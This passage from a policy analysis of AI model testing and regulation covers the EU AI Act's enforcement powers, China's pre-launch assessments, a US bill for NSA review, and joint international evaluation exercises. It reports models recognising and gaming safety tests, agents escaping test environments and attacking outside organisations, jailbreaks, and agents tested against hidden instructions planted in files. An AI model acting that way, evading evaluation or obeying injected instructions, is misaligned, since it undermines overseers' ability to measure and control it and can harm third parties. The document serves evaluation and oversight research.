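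A legislature could create a defence for anyone who tests in good faith and reports the findings responsibly. That would protect more people than Britain's list of authorised testers, though each researcher would depend on a court accepting the defence. Alternatively, a regulator could approve researchers and oblige companies to cooperate with them. The EU's Digital Services Act works this way for data held by very large online platforms, and national authorities decide which researchers qualify.

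Developers have reasonable objections. An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and closing accounts is one of a company's main defences against misuse. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak, others will copy it. Someone who probes a live product might also come across other customers' data.

Delaying publication would deal with much of the second objection, and a rule against accessing other people's data would deal with the third. Distinguishing researchers from attackers is harder. If researchers had to register their accounts with the developer, the developer could treat those accounts differently and the test would lose its value. Researchers could instead file their plans with a university or a regulator before they begin. The developer would learn of a plan only if it closed the researcher's account and the researcher appealed, and it would then have to restore access. An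 attacker would have no such plan to support an appeal.

### Changing products and artificial questions

A company can change a hosted chatbot without telling anyone. The Dutch results describe four products as they were in autumn 2025, and a developer could have removed the bias since then or made it worse. Testers therefore need to record the date and any version number, and to run the same questions again later. CAISI has not always kept its measurements comparable. The censorship scores that NIST published for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, can't be compared with those for DeepSeek, so they don't show whether Chinese models are becoming more or less censored.

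A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a tester who asks only once can easily miss a failure. For the same reason, a developer can truthfully say that it couldn't reproduce a failure. That reply is less convincing if the tester has published every answer and the number of attempts, rather than a single screenshot.

Testers' questions differ from those of real users, even when testers try to imitate them. Few people may ask a chatbot directly which party to vote for, and more may ask it to explain a tax policy, which the Dutch test of chatbots' voting advice didn't measure. The test also didn't measure how many voters followed the advice.

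Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. The House committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. An inspector who uses an ordinary account and writes like a customer gives the model fewer signs of a test than standard benchmark questions would.

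## What the law lets regulators demand, and what can follow

An inspector with an ordinary account cannot see a developer's test reports, and a testing institute sees them only if the developer agrees. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand these reports and access to the model itself. China requires tests before a public chatbot launches, and a bill in the US Congress would require government review of the most capable models.

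### From a conversation to a fine

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These extra duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights under an open licence, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, or is based outside the EU. But models that went on sale before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Commission could therefore act now over a model launched in September 2025 but not over one that the same company launched that June.

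The Commission, whose AI Office does this work, has five steps available.

| Step | Condition | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | None | Informal questions and advice |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs it for its work | Must supply the information by a deadline |
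| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information supplied is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Must give access to the model |
| Measures (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate"; an order to reduce a systemic risk also requires an evaluation that raised serious concern | Must correct the problem, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, after a chance to reply | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

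The dialogues began in 2025. The European Commission calls them the "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and says it will use formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its model gives no useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and supports this with a two-page summary. The Office can formally request the full test results. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the reply is still insufficient, the Office can examine the model itself after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can skip the request if it is investigating a systemic risk rather than checking compliance, according to the text of Article 92 reproduced by the law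 firm Mishcon de Reya.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets the rules for such an evaluation. The Commission must specify the access it wants and set a time limit. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that hinder the evaluation, which should rule out the usage caps that hamper testers who use the public product. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company cannot learn the test questions.

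The law allows the Commission more access than CAISI or AISI has described getting under any agreement, but no public account yet shows the Commission using that access.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which helps because few organisations are qualified to test for the most serious dangers. The developer can object to an expert in writing.

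According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. That clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. To make a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model first and find "serious and substantiated concern". It can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, and it can request a model's withdrawal, for which the article sets no separate condition beyond necessity. The evaluation requirement therefore makes a modest safety fix harder to demand than its seriousness would suggest.

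Under the July regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings with business secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while one with €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

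The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step, even a request for information, restarts that period. For conduct that ended in July 2026, a request in October 2026 would extend the deadline to October 2031. Restarts cannot extend the period beyond ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

### Who can prompt an investigation

The Commission's scientific panel has 60 independent experts on renewable 24-month terms. If the panel believes that a model poses a systemic risk, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which lets the Commission request information, evaluate the model and request measures. An alert needs a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, while a third of the members can authorise a request for information. The lower threshold is sensible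 because the panel often cannot tell whether an alert is justified until it has seen the developer's documents.

According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. No source reports that the panel issued an alert.

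Companies that build on someone else's model can file a complaint with the AI Office, for example when a recruitment firm cannot get the documentation it needs from the model's developer. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may matter more for safety because employees know things that customers can't see from a model's behavior, such as which tests the developer skipped.

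### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used its formal powers three weeks after it received them, when it sent developers requests for information. Accounts date the requests to either 24 or 29 August, and the earlier date is almost certainly right. It appears in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents developers in dealings with the Office, and in Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had already used the powers that week, according to *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. A Commission spokesman confirmed the requests the same day, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A law firm's article on Mondaq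 gives the later date, which was a Saturday. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, so her post is a likely source of the error.

Lawyers also describe the requests differently. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", while the article on Mondaq calls them legally binding. The confusion probably comes from another part of the Act, which covers finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Under that part, a company must answer only requests made by formal decision, though it can be fined for a misleading answer to a "simple" request. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction, and under it the developer "shall supply the information requested". Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140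 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen said, before the powers took effect, that such requests would "become mandatory".

The developers therefore had to answer, but Euractiv reports that the Commission would send another request before fining a company for not replying.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv reports that these requests were about copyright and went to firms that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal approaches. An unknown number of developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. The Commission sent no safety questions to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them, so a request did not in itself mean that a developer was under suspicion.

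The safety questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. Because the Code of Practice lets signatories choose their monitoring methods, the replies on monitoring could give officials their first chance to compare what the companies do. On 1 September the Commission described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

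### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission documents about their summer incidents, in which agents broke out of tests or reached the internet and attacked outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

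The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since, and that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November.

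This was not yet an investigation in the legal sense, although several news reports call it one. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open proceedings in December 2026, and that the decision could slip to January 2027. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, not that either company had broken the law. The Commission can close proceedings without imposing a fine.

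President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects the proceedings to add to the tension. The case is also legally awkward for the Commission because the models attacked during tests.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Legislators also wrote in the preamble that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market (quoted in gdpr.blog.hu, *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models*, 2024). Some lawyers conclude that the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the Act, regardless of what the agents did.

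In response, a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

This argument looks weak given the Act's wording. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available, and an agent that breaks into a server has not made anything available to customers. The reading would also produce odd results. The Act would apply if an escaped agent attacked a hospital in Lyon but might not if it attacked one in Melbourne, even though the developer had made the same mistake.

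The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a better argument, which is that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the Act applied only after launch. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

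The companies could reply that the duties in Article 55 fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A European Commission Q&A uses the same definition. On this view, the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no provider, so nobody had a duty to assess its risks.

The Commission could get around this if GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale in the EU. OpenAI would then have been Sol's provider and would have had to assess its risks, including the risks of running it without its filters in a laboratory. OpenAI might argue that the danger came from the test setup, not from the product its customers bought. That seems the weaker position, because a company testing its own product is still dealing with that product, but no court has ruled on the question.

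OpenAI and Anthropic could also object that the Hugging Face attack took place about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The duties had already applied to new models for almost a year by then, but the Commission might have to show that a failure in risk assessment continued into August.

If the companies are right, the law covers a model only once it is on sale, but the worst incidents of 2026 happened before that point or in tests kept apart from the product. If the Commission's official is right, a developer is liable only after a model escapes and reaches Europe. Developers would then have a reason to contain their models well, but officials would have no reason to inspect the containment beforehand. Only the argument from risk assessment would let the AI Office ask about containment before anything went wrong. It would also let officials ask about every internal experiment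 with an advanced model, and some developers would probably move their riskiest experiments to companies that sell nothing in the EU.

### China's test before launch

China requires testing before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for public services that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes general chatbots. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they don't cover internal testing either.

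The company tests its own model or hires someone to do it, then submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the method in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003. That document became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The risks range from inciting subversion of state power to discrimination, breach of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

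| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Software searches the answers for keywords | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| A classifier judges the answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

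The samples are large enough to be informative. A model that answers acceptably 88% of the time would pass a random test of 1,000 questions only about 3% of the time, and one that does so 92% of the time would pass about 99%. The limit on refusals is worth copying in other countries, because without it a chatbot could pass by refusing everything.

Because the company writes the question bank, it can train the model on similar questions until it passes. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also put their own questions to models. An employee of one company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation and that the whole process had taken months.

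The test also mainly covers what a chatbot may say. The 90% pass mark for acceptable answers and the 95% refusal rate do not measure whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and the questions are not designed to get round a model's safeguards as attackers do. CAISI easily jailbroke DeepSeek's models, which is consistent with this, though it tested downloaded weights and the Chinese assessment applies to a service with its filters on. Much of the effort goes into political censorship. A democratic government could borrow the structure (a question bank, published pass marks and a check for needless refusals) without the political categories, but it would then face the hard decision of which other questions a public chatbot must answer correctly.

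### The American AI Security Act

US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill addresses dangerous abilities rather than speech. According to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, it would require developers of covered models to give the NSA access before the first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

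The NSA would have 30 days to review a model after the developer handed it over, with a possible extension of 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

That last rule protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also means an agency with too few testers would let models through unexamined. A busy month would be enough to cause this. On 22 September 2026 alone, Anthropic launched one advanced model and OpenAI launched two.

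The rule on modified versions could matter as much as the deadline, because developers update hosted models often. The Commerce Department would write the regulations under the bill. If it counted every retraining as a substantial modification, the NSA would be reviewing models all the time. But a developer could make a model considerably better at hacking without a second review if the department counted only models released under a new name.

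Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA a similar role by agreement and ruled out compulsory licensing, so the bill would need the support of a president who has taken the opposite view. The bill went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

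Existing US law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, compel companies to produce documents and testimony. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a developer that made false claims about its safety testing. It has no general power to test a model before release. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*).

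### Compulsory and voluntary testing compared

The four arrangements differ most in when officials see a model and who does the testing.

| | Agreements with CAISI and AISI | EU AI Act | China | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before or after release, as agreed | Mostly after release | Before a public launch | Before release |
| Who tests | Government staff | AI Office or appointed experts | The company, with official checks | NSA |
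| Can officials stop a release? | No | Yes, under conditions | Yes | Yes, unless they miss the deadline |
| Status | In use | Requests sent; no known compulsory evaluation | In use | Introduced in Congress |

Opponents of compulsory access expect developers to hand over only what the law requires. The Commission's July regulation partly addresses this by letting the Commission specify what developers must provide, including model weights. But a legal order cannot easily obtain knowledge that is not written down. AISI's testers benefited from months of exchange with OpenAI, and an engineer who fears a fine will probably say less. Voluntary disclosure has also fallen short, as the AI Office found with the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

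Agreements get results much faster when the developer cooperates. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The Commission received the companies' replies 136 days after the Hugging Face attack began, if KultureGeek's date is right, and OpenAI launched three new models in the meantime. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the Commission had no formal powers until August. The rest comes from steps that protect companies from arbitrary decisions, such as written reasons and time to reply. A government that skipped these steps would face the objections that critics raised when Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June.

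A review before release has a different drawback, because it delays every model, including the safe ones. CAISI estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by eight months, and AISI estimates about four in some areas, so sixty days equals between a quarter and a half of that lead. The developer could keep working during the review, so it would delay the model's release but not the developer's research.

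Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is a good argument for having the NSA review cyberattack risks, where the most useful test questions may be secret. It is weaker for biology, and weaker still for questions such as whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice, which an intelligence agency has no special knowledge of. The EU appoints experts for each evaluation, which is more flexible, provided enough of them are independent of the developers.

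**Driving models away.** A developer can respond to a demanding law by leaving the market, and there is some precedent. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from EU customers and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Axios reported at the time that Meta's difficulty was with data protection law, not the AI Act. A general withdrawal seems unlikely because the EU is a large market, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all signed its Code of Practice. Delays and reduced versions are more plausible.

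Withdrawal would also do little against the danger that most worries governments. An agent running in California can attack a server in Europe even if its developer sells nothing there. Once a company has published a model's weights, a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

The Commission starts with dialogue and keeps its formal powers in reserve, which is probably the best available compromise. Developers have a reason to cooperate early, and officials can use the formal powers if they do not. This approach depends on the threat being credible, and the case against OpenAI and Anthropic will be the first real evidence of whether it is. If the Commission opens proceedings and a court later decides that tests are exempt, developers will know that they can refuse questions about unreleased models, and the AI Office will again depend on their consent to get answers.

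## Joint testing between countries

The AI Office, AISI and CAISI often need to test the same models, but each works under its own law or agreements with developers. In principle, one country could test a model and the others could rely on the result. Government testers have run three joint exercises since 2024 to prepare for this, and found that two competent teams can easily get different scores for the same model.

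### The network of testing bodies

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member, though CAISI and AISI both test Chinese models.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The new name drops the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. The UK became the network's coordinator at the same meeting. NIST has said that CAISI will use the network's discussions partly to "advocate for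 U.S. interests".

In February 2026 the network listed eight points its members agree on, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, testers should decide beforehand what a test is for, and others should be able to repeat the test. The members did not agree on how much testers should publish or how to test complete products.

The network finished its first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in time for a July meeting in Seoul. It covers tests graded by software or another AI model. It leaves out tests of agents and tests that try to bypass safeguards, the kinds most relevant to that summer's incidents. The network plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

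### Three teams and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test of Llama-3.1 405B, a model with published weights. They used well-known public tests because they wanted to compare their methods, not to learn anything new about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

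| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 89.9%, then 96.2% after a correction | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), score out of 100 for matching the right answer | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Worked examples in the reading prompt | 4 | None | None |
| Reading prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Instructions in the reading prompt | Basic | Basic | Detailed |

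In the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of an answer, and a model that runs out of space before it states its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning is correct. Their programs also extracted the final number from the model's text in different ways.

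In the reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored more than nine points higher than in the British team's test. The American score is probably closer to the best the model can do, and the British score to what an ordinary user would get. Both teams reported margins of error of 0.6 points or less, far too small to cover the effect of the different prompts.

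The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples in the prompt were all in English, which may have caused part of the gap.

### The same questions in ten languages

In the next exercise, published in February 2025, the members tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The questions concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Partner institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers in languages their staff spoke. A third AI model graded the same answers.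 Japan and Australia also ran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems.

Human judges accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and jailbreaks were the main weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably.

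The AI grader disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the grader accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and suggested asking a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human judge rejected it. A team that relied on the grader alone could have reported a Japanese score almost 19 points from the human one, more than the average gap between the two models.

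Translation can also change what a question tests. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian testers pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Helping someone copy it there is not a failure, though the same answer could be one in another country.

### Agents that handle money and private data

The network's largest and most recently published exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides it into tests on fraud and leaks of private information, led by Singapore, and tests on cyberattacks, led by the UK. The network published the results in July 2025.

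For the fraud and privacy tests, Singapore gave each agent 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with tools that simulated actions such as sending an email. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone money or private data. The remaining requests were innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. Native speakers from the partner institutes reviewed what each agent did and decided whether it passed.

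One agent ran on a large model that only its developer can host, and the other on a smaller model with published weights. The large model passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one passed 23%.

| Language | Large closed model | Smaller model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

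The pass rate combines safety with competence, so these figures don't mean that the large model caused harm in more than half of the tasks. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request and, in some tasks, if it could not operate the tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed because the agent did not carry them out properly.

Both agents did better in Farsi than in English when the user's request was innocent, even if a file contained a hidden instruction, but this may be misleading. The agents' tools failed more often in Farsi, so the Canadian team that analysed the results suspected that the agents were just worse at following hidden instructions in that language. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

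The exercise was also too small to rank the languages. If an agent were equally good in English and Farsi, a test with 156 independent tasks in each language would still produce a gap as large as the large model's about one time in twelve by chance. Singapore ran each task only once per model and language. The large model's English pass rate is 57.1% in Canada's chapter but 60% in France's. The teams may have differed in how they treated tasks that nobody could classify.

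### When graders and translators disagree

Two AI models also graded the agents. The better one disagreed with the human judges on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. These disagreements are larger than most of the gaps between languages in the table. Both graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than the human judges, though stricter in Mandarin. For example, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent.

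The human judges also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases for each task before the test.

Testing agents also made translation harder, because the testers had to translate computer code as well as questions. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent will search for someone who isn't in the database. In one Hindi task, one of the two agents translated the names into English and failed, while the other kept them in Hindi. Some agents also complicated the tests by noticing that the tools were simulated, and one produced false personal data while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly".

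### Changing one setting at a time

In the cyberattack tests, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models with published weights on 119 puzzles from two public collections, Intercode and Cybench. They began with the same settings and ten attempts at each puzzle. Each team then changed some of the settings to see how much the results depended on them.

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
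| A different collection of puzzles | Very large: one model solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts |
| A higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random | A clear drop for one model, little change for the other |
| Twice as many tokens per attempt (5 million instead of 2.5 million) | Almost none |
| Extra instructions to reason step by step | No statistically significant effect |
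| Removing one of the agent's main tools | Usually small, because the agents found another way |

The temperature-sensitive model tried more than twice as many different actions at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its Intercode score fell by 39%. The summary of the cyberattack tests contradicts the detailed analysis by attributing this drop to the other model.

Prompts had little effect here, although the American team's prompt had made a large difference in the pilot's reading test. Testers therefore can't assume that a setting that made little difference in one test will make little difference in the next. The result for tokens also dates quickly, since later models such as Claude Mythos Preview benefited from far larger token budgets.

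One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the Intercode puzzles, and the other model did so for 57%. Two teams that each tried such a puzzle once would often get different results, even if neither had made a mistake. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which ruined four of ten attempts. Another puzzle required a download that the test computers blocked, so both models failed it every time. Signs of such faults appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around many of them, but a test with these faults partly measures how each country set up its computers.

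### Which countries run the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what every member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. The US did not take part in the agent exercise, although the cyberattack tests used CAISI's version of Cybench.

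Kenya's role grew from judging answers in Kiswahili to writing ten fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Kenyan staff were therefore well placed to notice that the graders performed poorly in Kiswahili but had little control over them. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the records whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would also make the results more credible, because a country that has run the tests itself can check a partner's claims.

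### Inspect and the case for common code

AISI's free software, Inspect, divides a test into parts that institutes can exchange. The complete test, called a task, combines a set of questions, a solver and a scorer. The solver gets an answer from the model. In the pilot's mathematics test, it would add the worked examples, ask for step-by-step reasoning and send the question. For an agent, it also provides tools and runs the agent until it finishes or reaches a limit. The scorer compares the answer with the correct one, either by matching text or by asking another model to grade it.

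The pilot's mathematics gap arose because institutes used different answer limits and extracted the final number differently. Running the same task with the same settings prevents both problems. Institutes can also change the solver and keep the scorer to learn how much of a difference in results comes from the prompt. NAAIMES recommends always using the same scoring to compare models, but accepts different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Testers should then refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another that they have not looked at.

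Testers who use the same code can still get different results. Companies that host the same model may compress it differently or limit how much text it can process, and a model's answers can vary even when its temperature is zero. The guide therefore tells testers to record the host, the model version, the settings and the exact version of the code.

Shared code can also spread a mistake. If every institute used a scorer that misread some correct answers, they would all get the same wrong score. The pilot's teams noticed their problem because they had tested the model separately, using both Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's free testing software. It would be sensible for at least one partner to keep writing its own version of important tests.

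### American and British tests of unreleased models

The network's exercises used models that anyone could already obtain. After agreeing in April 2024 to work together, the American and British institutes tested models before their release. They published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and another on OpenAI's o1 a month later. Each institute ran its own tests, which covered dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks, among other subjects.

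This was possible because both governments had their own agreements with the developers, so neither needed to give the other a model. Their later joint work includes an assessment of Kimi K3 and a paper on analysing test records. Testing by two countries gives faster and more useful warnings than the network's exercises, but the other eight members learn only what the two choose to tell them.

### What countries can share

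Countries have gone furthest in sharing methods, because free software and general advice reveal few secrets. Test questions are harder to share. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold successful jailbreaks and material on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. A leak would also make the test unreliable. If a model could answer half of a 100-question test and learned 20 of the answers from a leak, it would score about 60 instead of 50. Each country that holds the questions is another place they could leak from.

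For its two later exercises, the network published scores without naming the models. In the language exercise, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 points in some categories, but a Kenyan hospital choosing between them could not tell which was safer. Withholding the names is understandable because the members intended to study testing methods, but it makes the results less useful to the public. Publishing results for unreleased models can also be risky, because they may contain a developer's trade secrets or describe a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed.

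**Access to models.** Membership in the network does not entitle a country to access another member's models. Developers grant access, and a government can object, as the Trump administration did in its autumn 2026 dispute with Britain. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, the administration wanted to be sure that American models were secure before partners received them. An institute without access could send its test questions to one that has access and receive only the scores. But it would have to trust its partner with the questions, so this works only between close allies.

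No country is known to accept another country's test of a general-purpose model as proof of compliance with its own law. Medical device regulators offer a precedent, as the US, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan use a shared programme in which one audit covers a manufacturer's quality controls for several countries. The EU's AI Act allows agreements under which foreign organisations could assess high-risk systems, but these assessments would not cover general-purpose models.

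Recognising each other's test results would save governments and developers from repeating work, but it requires much closer agreement than the network has achieved. If the law set a pass mark of 95% on the pilot's mathematics test, the same model would pass in Washington and Singapore and fail in London, even after the teams had corrected their code. Countries also test for different things. China's compulsory test covers political content that European law doesn't prohibit, and a foreign regulator could check little of a classified American test. Political leaders disagree about global rules too. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards", and President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

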